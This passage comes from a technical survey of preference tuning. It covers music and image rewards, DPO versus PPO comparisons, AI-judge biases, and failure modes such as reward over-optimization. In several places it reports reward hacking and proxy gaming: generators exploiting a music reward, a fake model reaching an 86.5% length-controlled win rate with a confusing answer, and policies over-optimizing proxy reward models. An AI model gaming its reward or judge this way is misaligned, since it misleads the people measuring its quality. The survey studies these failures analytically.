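Kim and colleagues used TuneJury to improve generators in three ways, including best-of-$n$ sampling and adjusting each clip's starting noise by following the gradient of the score. Adjusting the noise raised the average score of TangoFlux, a flow-based generator, from −0.98 to 0.58 and brought its clips closer to a collection of real music. The score of another generator, SAO-small, rose less, from 0.16 to 0.40, and its clips moved further from the real music.

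The third resembled reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT). A small generator produced 900 clips, and the team trained it on the 90 highest-scoring ones. In the best case, the average score rose by 0.42, which predicts that listeners would prefer a new clip about 60% of the time. But the clips' distance from real music grew from 1.76 to 2.43, and the score collapsed in a test with repeated rounds. The team also trained and tested on the same 100 prompts.

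The evidence that TuneJury reflects taste is its accuracy on held-out pairs. The TuneJury paper argues that this reward exploitation is also evidence, since random noise would not produce such a pattern, but a reward model that favored loud music could produce it too. Using TuneJury in training still needs to be tested with listeners, because the reported gains are in its own score and other automatic measures.

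Automatic rewards for music can also conflict with listeners' judgments. In MusicRL, which combined human preferences with automatic rewards, the score for matching the text prompt fell as listeners' overall ratings rose, according to a review by Broukhim and colleagues.

### When the input is sound but the output is text

Speech translation and audio captioning models take in sound but output text, so DPO and related methods can be applied without changes. However, the outputs a model produces for the same input tend to be very similar, which makes it hard for annotators to prefer one over another.

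Zhou, Liu and Cao, in *Advancing Audio-Based Text Generation with Imbalanced Preference Optimization*, solve this by having two models compete. Each translates the same clip, and an annotator picks the better translation. The method then gives the winner's label to the winning model's other top candidates, and does the same for the loser. It trains both models with a loss like KTO's. (They abbreviate their method to IPO, but it is unrelated to identity preference optimization.)

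Preference tuning on 400 human judgments per language improved Chinese-to-English translation for both OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's stronger SeamlessM4T. Whisper's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 18.4 to 22.9, and SeamlessM4T's rose from 23.0 to 27.1. With only 100 judgments, Whisper reached 21.7. Some of Whisper's gain is distillation, because it was also trained on SeamlessM4T translations that people preferred to its own. Distillation explains less of SeamlessM4T's gain, because Whisper's translations were usually worse.

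In a larger test with 15 languages, GPT-4 replaced the annotators and saw the reference translations while judging. The gains in that test partly reflect access to the right answers, so they do not measure what preference data alone can do.

### Invented details in answers about images

Models that answer questions about images also write text, and the image is part of the prompt. Their typical fault is hallucination, which here means describing things that aren't in the picture. A model may add a refrigerator to its description of a kitchen because the two often appear together in its training data.

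Ordinary preference pairs address this only indirectly. If the accurate answer is also shorter or more cautious, the policy can learn to prefer brevity or caution without relying any more on the image. The main methods therefore try to make the policy learn from the error itself instead of these other differences.

**LLaVA-RLHF** (2023) applied the full RLHF sequence to models that read images, using about 10,000 human comparisons. Because the reward model can also misread an image, and the policy could exploit its mistakes, LLaVA-RLHF gave the reward model extra facts such as human-written captions. On LLaVA-Bench, the tuned model reached 94% of the score of GPT-4 working from text descriptions, compared with 87% for the best earlier method. It also scored 60% higher than other models on MMHal-Bench, a test for hallucination.

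**RLHF-V** (2023) asks annotators to correct the wrong segments of an answer. The corrected answer becomes the chosen output and the original the rejected one, so the two differ mainly where the error was. Its "dense" version of DPO also gives the changed tokens more weight in each answer's log-probability:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{changed}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

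Here $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of changed ones. If 5 of an answer's 50 tokens changed and $\gamma$ is 5, the changed tokens carry 36% of the weight instead of 10%. With only 1,400 annotated examples, RLHF-V reduced its starting model's hallucination rate by 34.8%.

**POVID** (2024) needs no human labels. It uses correct answers from an existing dataset as the chosen outputs, and GPT-4V adds plausible errors to them to create about 17,000 rejected ones. Because these errors may differ from the policy's own, POVID also adds noise to the images during training to obscure their content, and treats the policy's resulting outputs as rejected. Its developers reported fewer hallucinations and better results on general benchmarks.

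Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe other ways to produce rejected answers, including misleading prompts. They warn that a slightly distorted image sometimes leads to a better answer than the clean one, which reverses the preference label. They also note that when video models generate their own preference data, the data can favor answers that sound plausible but don't match the video.

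### Why the gains are hard to attribute

RLHF-V beat LLaVA-RLHF on hallucination with about a seventh as many labels. This suggests that corrections are more useful than comparisons, but the projects also used different starting models and different algorithms (PPO for LLaVA-RLHF and a form of DPO for RLHF-V), and any of these differences could explain the result. Relative reductions are also difficult to compare across starting models, because a 34.8% cut would lower a hallucination rate of 60% to 39%, but a rate of 20% only to 13%.

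Amirloo and colleagues argued in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) that studies across the field varied the dataset, the starting model and the training method together, so it was unclear which had produced the improvements. They examined these choices separately and found that combining offline and online training helped in some settings.

They also created pairs with their own method, which hides parts of the image from the model while it writes the rejected answer. This method needs no annotators or stronger outside model, yet its results were competitive with those of earlier methods. At least some of the gains credited to human corrections or to GPT-4V may therefore come from contrasting answers grounded in the image with answers that are not, however the pairs are made.

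### Can one signal train a model to both read and generate images?

Some 2026 models can both answer questions about images and generate images. They usually write text one token at a time and generate images with a flow model. In principle, training on a single reward could improve both abilities.

*UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this question. It trains a model, based on the open model BAGEL, that first writes out its reasoning and a more detailed version of the user's prompt, then generates the image. A reward model scores only the final image. GRPO calculates one advantage from that score and applies it to both the text tokens and the denoising steps.

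The team compared this with tuning only one of the two parts. Prompt fit is the share of checks that the images passed, as judged by a vision-language model on 150 prompts, and GenEval tests composition. All the versions in the table write out their reasoning first:

| Part tuned | Prompt fit | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (SFT only) | 0.777 | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.808 | 0.88 |
| Image generator only | 0.821 | 0.86 |
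| Both (UniGRPO) | 0.838 | 0.90 |

Joint tuning was best on both tests, though its gain in prompt fit (0.061) was smaller than the sum of the two separate gains (0.075). This suggests that better prompts and a better generator partly fix the same failures.

The reward doesn't score the reasoning. In one example, the model's reasoning starts by calling the picture "accurate; no alterations are necessary", although no picture exists yet. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that flawed reasoning can still lead to a good image and propose rewarding the intermediate steps. Their main tests measure only image generation, so UniGRPO shows that one reward can train two kinds of output, but not that it can improve a model's ability to read images.

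*SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes a model whose text and image parts share attention but have separate parameters. The developers expected competing goals to interfere with one another, so they trained four copies separately as experts in aesthetics, text rendering, infographics and image editing. The aesthetics expert needed two rewards, because optimizing for looks alone can make text in images less legible. The editing reward is the lowest of several scores, so an edit that follows the instruction but spoils the background still scores badly.

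The developers then distilled the experts into the final model. As it generates images, this model is trained to match the relevant expert's denoising direction at points along the way. The developers kept the part of the model that handles understanding frozen during this step.

The model performs about as well as its predecessor on tests of understanding. It scored 73.9 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, compared with its predecessor's 74.8, and 68.5 on HallusionBench, compared with 67.8. *SenseNova-U1.5* presents this as evidence that better image generation need not harm understanding. But the understanding part was frozen during the last stage, so that stage could do little to change it, and any changes probably come from earlier training.

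SUDER (2025) comes closer to a shared signal by using a model's image generation and image description to score each other. When the model generates an image from a description, its reward is the probability it assigns to that description given the image. When it describes an image, its reward is the probability it assigns to the original image given the description. This needs no human preferences, but it rewards consistency rather than accuracy. A model that draws horses when asked for zebras, and also labels horses as zebras, would get a high reward for both mistakes.

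## Which methods come out ahead in fair comparisons?

Researchers have compared preference-tuning methods most thoroughly on text, but even there the best method depends on the test, the model's size and how carefully each method was tuned.

### AI judges and length control

Asking people to compare thousands of answers is slow, so most papers use a strong language model as the judge instead. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses 500 harder prompts from real users and compares against answers from an older GPT-4 model.

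AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either brief or wordy, which moved its win rate against its own normal answers between 22.9% and 64.3%. They then added length control to AlpacaEval. It fits a logistic model to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + b\,g(\Delta) + c_x\big)$$

Here $a$ is the gap in quality between the two models, $g(\Delta)$ is a capped measure of the difference in length, and $c_x$ is an adjustment for the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. If a model's only advantage is a length term of 0.8, its raw win rate is 69% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate stayed between 41.9% and 51.6% whether it was told to be brief or wordy.

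The correction adjusts only for length, so headings, bullet points, a confident tone and deliberate tricks can still sway the judge. In another 2024 experiment, a fake model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by giving every prompt the same meaningless answer, which was worded to confuse the judge.

Judges' preference for their own model family affects test results as well as training data. Many models tested on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, were trained on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. A high win rate may therefore partly reflect a match with GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people share them.

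Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared their judge, GPT-5-nano, with three human annotators on 60 questions in each of two subjects. The judge agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, and people agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. But the judge missed repetition that was easy to see across many answers. After a model was trained on a larger model's summaries, about 10% of its news summaries followed one template, which began "The article discusses" and went on to what "the author" argues or advises, compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. The repetition didn't lower the win rate because each summary was fluent and the judge saw only one at a time.

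Win rates also depend on the judge's instructions. Models trained on an engineering forum often answered cooking questions in the style of engineers, and the judge rated those answers helpful. When Karouzos and colleagues instructed the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style for the subject, the win rate of a DPO model trained on that forum fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of a DPO model trained on cooking answers rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

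### Human votes and tests of reward models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, and a gap of 100 points means that the higher-scoring model wins 64% of the time. The test is hard to prepare for because visitors write their own prompts. However, visitors rarely check facts, and the length and formatting of an answer also influence their votes. The site introduced a correction for style in 2024.

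Developers can also tune a model for these voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental, chattier version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second, but the version it released ranked 32nd. Each model needs thousands of votes, so researchers can't use the site to compare 20 loss functions.

RewardBench, which tests reward models on pairs of answers, soon became too easy, with the best models scoring above 90%. RewardBench 2, from 2025, has new prompts, and the reward model must usually pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

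A reward model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that training with it will produce a good policy. RewardBench 2 found that its scores predicted the results of best-of-$n$ sampling well but predicted the results of PPO less reliably, particularly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

### PPO against DPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led many academic benchmarks while the best-known commercial assistants used PPO. They compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming.

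The dialogue comparison used Llama 2 7B tuned on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%. PPO also scored highest on a reward model that was not used in training.

DPO's safety depended heavily on the data and the starting model. Starting from a general SFT model, only 55.4% of DPO's answers were safe. Further SFT on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful, since it had learned from those pairs which of two acceptable answers was more useful. PPO reached 99.5% from the general SFT model and was more helpful than the final DPO model. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety (99.9%) but not on helpfulness.

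PPO's largest wins were in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the team generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. Since the model solved 15% before DPO, the score of zero suggests that the DPO run broke down, so it is weak evidence of how well a working run would do.

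The programming tests also provide little evidence about learning from preferences. PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed every test case and 0 otherwise, so it had no flawed reward model to exploit. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, PPO scored slightly below SFT with a 7-billion-parameter model (29.4% against 30.0%) but well above it with a 34-billion-parameter model (44.4% against 38.6%).

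Later in 2024, Ivison and colleagues separated the effects of the data from those of the algorithm. They tuned Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on 14 preference datasets and compared PPO with DPO. PPO outscored DPO by up to 2.5 points in math and 1.2 in general skills. Good preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. A larger reward model gave PPO up to 5 more points in math but made little difference elsewhere.

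Raheja and Pochhi cite the gaps of 8 points between datasets and 2.5 points between algorithms as proof that data quality matters more than the algorithm. The conclusion is plausible, but the two figures are maximums on different skills. Comparing 14 datasets but only two algorithms also makes the effect of data look larger. If datasets and algorithms varied equally in their effects, the gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets would average about three times the gap between two algorithms.

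### How an untuned baseline creates a winner

The PPO experiments by Xu and colleagues show how much tuning can matter. These are the results for the 34-billion-parameter model on APPS's introductory problems, with five attempts per problem:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| PPO with normalized advantages | 38.1% |
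| PPO with larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| PPO with a slowly moving reference model as well | 44.4% |

DPO beats the untuned PPO by 16 points but loses to the tuned version by 10, so a paper that used the untuned PPO as its baseline would have reported that DPO is better. The same changes made little difference in dialogue, where even the untuned PPO beat DPO on the separate reward model's score. A setting that works on one task can therefore fail badly on another.

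A method can come out ahead just because it was tuned more, even when the settings make no real difference, because scores vary by chance between training runs. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a team runs the established method once and its own method at 24 settings, then reports the best score for each, its own method will lead by about 4 points on average.

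SimPO led DPO by 10 points in the RainbowPO experiments, but more training and tuning of both methods cut that lead to about 5.

### Direct methods with equal tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight direct methods. Each method started from the same SFT model, trained on the same pairs and was tried with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates.

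This required splitting ORPO's single stage in two. The original ORPO, trained from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training with only ORPO's preference term raised the rate to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. The team then added a $\beta$ to ORPO and to ASFT, a similar method that raises the odds of the chosen answer and lowers those of the rejected one separately. Tuning $\beta$ added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, where ASFT did badly with $\beta$ at its default value, tuning added 43 points to its win rate.

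The table shows each method at its best settings. GPT-4 models judged the responses on both tests. For the tuned models, the 95% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard are about ±2 points.

| Method | How the loss treats a pair | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 2.6 | 35.6 |
| DPO | Compares the two answers | 19.0 | 91.2 |
| IPO | Compares | 19.1 | 91.4 |
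| SimPO | Compares | 21.5 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | Compares | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| APO-zero | Scores each answer separately | 17.3 | 92.6 |
| NCA | Separately | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Separately | 15.2 | 91.4 |
| ASFT | Separately | 13.5 | 87.2 |

All eight methods improve greatly on SFT alone. The four that compare answers all did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 than the four that score answers separately, but the differences among the four that compare answers are mostly within the margin of error. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this division was the most extreme on every measure ($p = 0.014$). The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, although the best single method there was IPO on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO on Arena-Hard.

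The split did not appear clearly with the 3-billion-parameter model, either on general chat or on summaries, where nearly every method won more than 90% of comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that model capacity explains this. A method that scores answers separately may use some capacity to raise or lower the implicit rewards of all the answers to a prompt together, a shift that DPO's loss ignores. This would hurt results only on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither kind of method does well on very hard ones.

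That explanation is still tentative, and the advantage may not hold for all data. In Vu and colleagues' speech experiments, APO-zero and NCA did far less damage than DPO when the chosen outputs were human recordings that differed a lot from the model's own speech.

In the same experiments, about 10% of the SFT data, or some 20,000 conversations, was enough for the tuned models to reach at least 95% of their full-data performance on AlpacaEval 2.

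### The tables in two surveys

Liu and colleagues, in their survey of DPO, tested nine methods on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks covering instruction-following, math, science and reasoning. They tuned two models that had only had SFT on public conversations (the "base" columns) and two finished chat models (the "chat" columns). These are the average scores:

| Method | Mistral 7B base | Llama 3 8B base | Mistral 7B chat | Llama 3 8B chat |
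|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| RRHF | 25.2 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 38.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 27.5 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| CPO | 26.4 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 38.6 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| R-DPO | 26.0 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 38.5 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

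In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ORPO has the highest average on the Mistral base model and leads there in instruction-following, math and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. They conclude that this holds for both base models, but on Llama ORPO comes fourth, behind SLiC-HF, KTO and SimPO, and doesn't lead on any of those three benchmarks. It comes last on one chat model and ties for last on the other.

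Most of ORPO's lead on Mistral comes from IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions. ORPO scored 28.4 on it, while the next-best method scored 12.9 and the SFT model 3.4. Across the other five benchmarks, ORPO averaged 32.2 and KTO 31.8. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so chance alone can't explain a gap of 15 points, but a starting score of 3.4 suggests something was wrong with the SFT model's answers or their format.

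On the Mistral chat model, none of the nine methods matched the untuned model's score of 34.9. On the Llama chat model, only RRHF beat the untuned model, by 0.1 points. These results show that preference tuning seldom adds ability to a finished chat model and can slightly reduce it. They don't show that preference tuning failed, because the benchmarks measure correct answers and instruction following, not which answers people prefer. With margins this small and no estimate of the variation between runs, we can't tell from the table which method is best.

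Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most developers because, they say, it consistently outperforms DPO. Their main evidence is a table of length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, starting from Llama 3 8B, in which SimPO scores 31.5%, PPO 28.4%, ORPO 26.3% and DPO 25.1%.

The source of these numbers is unclear. The PPO row cites the InstructGPT paper, which came out two years before Llama 3, and the papers cited for DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO also predate Llama 3. The citations may only credit the inventors of each method, but then the results have no cited source. The SimPO paper reported 22.0% for SimPO on the base version of Llama 3 8B and 44.7% on the chat version, and neither figure matches the table's.

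Better evidence for SimPO includes the RainbowPO experiments and SimPO's high Arena-Hard score under equal tuning. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) retested the models released with the SimPO paper, using the newer GPT-4.1 as the judge, and SimPO stayed ahead of KTO. All of this evidence comes from AI judgments of chat answers. On the ability benchmarks in the survey of DPO, SimPO beats DPO on one model and trails it on three.

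SimPO is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who wants better chat answers and can tune it, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general default. For example, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* that DPO was more stable and more effective than its variants for imitating individual users' writing styles. Raheja and Pochhi's guide also has a row for developers who have only good-or-bad verdicts, but the row has no recommendation because KTO is not among the five methods the guide covers.

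### Do the rankings hold across model sizes?

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs in one shared codebase. The models were chat versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on school math problems, with preference pairs built from the models' own answers, and the main test was GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems of the same kind. These are the percentages of correct answers:

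| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO is the worst of these methods at the three smaller model sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. SFT is the best offline method at 1.5 billion but produces almost no gain at 7 billion. Li concludes that how methods rank on small models doesn't predict how they rank on larger ones.

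Much of the reversal comes from the format of the answers. The scores in the table count an answer only if the model writes it in the expected form. The untuned 3-billion-parameter model therefore scores only 10.7%, compared with 62.9% under flexible scoring, which accepts numbers written in other ways. At 7 billion parameters, flexible scoring lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and raises SFT's by 3.9 points to about 80.3%. This reduces the gap between them from more than 9 points to about 0.6.

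SimPO's results at small sizes may also reflect its settings. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$ for SimPO, as for DPO, with a target margin $\gamma$ of 0.5. But SimPO averages over tokens, so it normally needs a $\beta$ of 2 or more. At 0.1, a pair reaches the target margin only when the chosen answer's tokens are on average $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148, times as likely as the rejected answer's. With $\beta = 2$, a factor of 1.28 is enough. Since almost no pair can come near the target at 0.1, training gives every pair nearly the same weight, whether or not the model already ranks it correctly.

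SimPO won at 7 billion parameters with the same settings, so the settings don't explain the whole pattern. Those runs also differed in training only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) instead of the full model. Li tested LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found it had little effect, but lacked the resources for full training at 7 billion.

In a second experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 direct methods, five times each. None beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li infers that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 point. Li also compares the many DPO variants to the many versions of generative adversarial networks (an older kind of image generator), most of which were no better than the original.

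The results don't rule out useful differences. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, but five runs each were too few for even that 4.1-point gap to pass the strict threshold for 19 comparisons ($p < 0.0026$). The five runs also may not have been independent, because the software failed to pass the random seed to the part that orders the data. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. It is safer to conclude that no variant has shown a reliable advantage at its default settings.

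GRPO's result at 1.5 billion parameters is clearer. Over three runs, it beat SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9, but took about six times as long to train as SFT. Its reward came from correct answers, however, so this is evidence for online training with a checkable reward. Two other versions of GRPO did much worse. One of them, CISPO, scored 5.2%, far below the untuned model, in a run that Li describes as a pathological failure.

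The choice of method hardly mattered outside the kind of problem used in training. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the best and worst methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on MATH, a harder set of math problems, and 0.5 on general reasoning tests. The study didn't test whether people or AI judges preferred the answers.

### When the subject changes

Karouzos and colleagues asked whether the rankings survive a change of subject. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. The judge compared each summary with one written by a person:

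| Method | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

DPO is far ahead on Reddit posts, the kind of text it trained on, but level with PPO and GRPO on news. A comparison on Reddit alone would have made DPO look like by far the best method. PPO scores lower than the SFT model on Reddit, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to unstable training, so its good result on news is not clear evidence that it generalizes better.

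Changing the training data made more difference than changing the method. When summaries of news articles written by a larger model were used as the preferred answers, the win rate on news rose to 78.5% for DPO, 80.2% for GRPO, 82.4% for ORPO and 83.0% for KTO. Plain SFT on those summaries did best, with 83.4%, so the preference methods did not improve on imitation here. A tenth of the new data worked about as well as all of it.

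Sometimes the method still matters. With another model, OLMo 3 7B, 95.6% of answers in the new subject area were safe after SFT on a larger model's answers to dangerous requests. Adding DPO lowered this to 63.1%, while the rate stayed above 95% with KTO and ORPO.

### What open developers chose

A few developers of open models have published their full recipes, and most used simple methods. For Tülu 3 (November 2024), the Allen Institute for AI published the average benchmark score after each stage: SFT, length-normalized DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

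| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

In Tülu 3, DPO raised the average score by 3 to 4 points, much more than DPO and its variants added to the finished chat models in Liu and colleagues' table. Tülu 3 applied DPO to its own SFT model, which had more room to improve, and the preference pairs included that model's own answers. RLVR came last and targeted only math and following precise instructions, while the average covers many other skills, so its small gain doesn't show that it is weaker than DPO.

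The institute kept the same three stages for Olmo 3 (November 2025) but changed how it built the preference pairs. The chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, so nobody had to judge which answer was better. More SFT on the chosen answers made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. The model evidently learned something from comparing strong and weak answers that it could not learn by imitating the strong ones.

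Other developers made similar choices. Meta used several rounds of SFT and DPO for Llama 3 (2024), with an extra SFT term to keep the preferred answers likely. Alibaba used offline DPO and then GRPO for Qwen 2.5. Hugging Face chose a version of APO for SmolLM3 (July 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, the group of methods that includes APO-zero did worse on Arena-Hard with the larger models, but there was no clear difference at 3 billion parameters.

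## How does preference tuning fail?

Preference tuning trains a model on a substitute for what people want, such as a reward model's score or a set of labeled pairs. Most of its failures come from optimizing that substitute too far, from flaws in the judgments behind it, or from outputs the data don't cover. These failures often occur together. For example, a model whose answers keep getting longer may also be over-optimizing its reward.

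### Over-optimization of a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues saw human ratings fall while the reward model's scores kept rising, but collecting enough human judgments to map the whole curve was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

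The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned policy and the starting one, the gain in gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve for best-of-$n$ sampling is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, quality peaks when $n$ is about 12. When $n$ is about 1,400, the selected answer is no better than a random one. The team chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

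Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from tuning, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

The KL penalty helped less than its central place in the theory suggests. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, which can still prevent the gold score from declining. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

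Random error in the reward model can't fully explain these curves. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average, so expected quality rises half as fast as the score but never falls. A decline requires another kind of error, such as consistently overrating some unusual outputs.

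The gold judge was a neural network that labeled every pair consistently, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where it peaks with human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that the experiment produced no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset, which a developer needs to decide how many labels to buy.

Several remedies improve the reward. D2PO keeps retraining its reward model on new judgments, and other projects average several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that averaging reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) instead restricts the policy's updates to directions followed during a trusted stretch of training. The Flow-GRPO and GARDO experiments showed that image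 generators over-optimize their rewards too.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it follows a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's.

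For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL distance and then fell. When $\beta$ allowed the policy to move far, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO also stayed closer to the reference model, as expected from its fixed target margin.

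Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the claim that win rates rise and then fall as $d$ increases, but it doesn't show that DPO follows the same law as reinforcement learning.

The decline is hard to detect from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate, so a developer has to generate outputs from several checkpoints and have them judged.

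Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage, since the loss doesn't control how much probability the policy gives to outputs missing from the data. They demonstrated this with a small network that chose among three actions at each step and learned from a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all lowered the probability of the two sequences in the pair and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

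### Likelihood displacement

In the worked DPO example, log-ratios of −5 and −10 give the same loss as the original +2 and −3, but make the chosen output about 150 times less likely than under the reference model. If the reference model gave the two outputs probabilities of 20% and 10%, the tuned model gives them 0.13% and 0.0005%. Other outputs gain nearly 30 percentage points of probability, and the loss doesn't depend on which outputs gain it.

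Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their simplest experiment, they used DPO on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was benign because the main gains went to versions of "Yes" with different capitalization or a space in front.

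The cause lies in how a language model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and has another list, $W_z$, for each possible next token $z$. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists. A DPO update moves the hidden state toward the chosen token's list and away from the rejected token's, which changes every other token's score in proportion to

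$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

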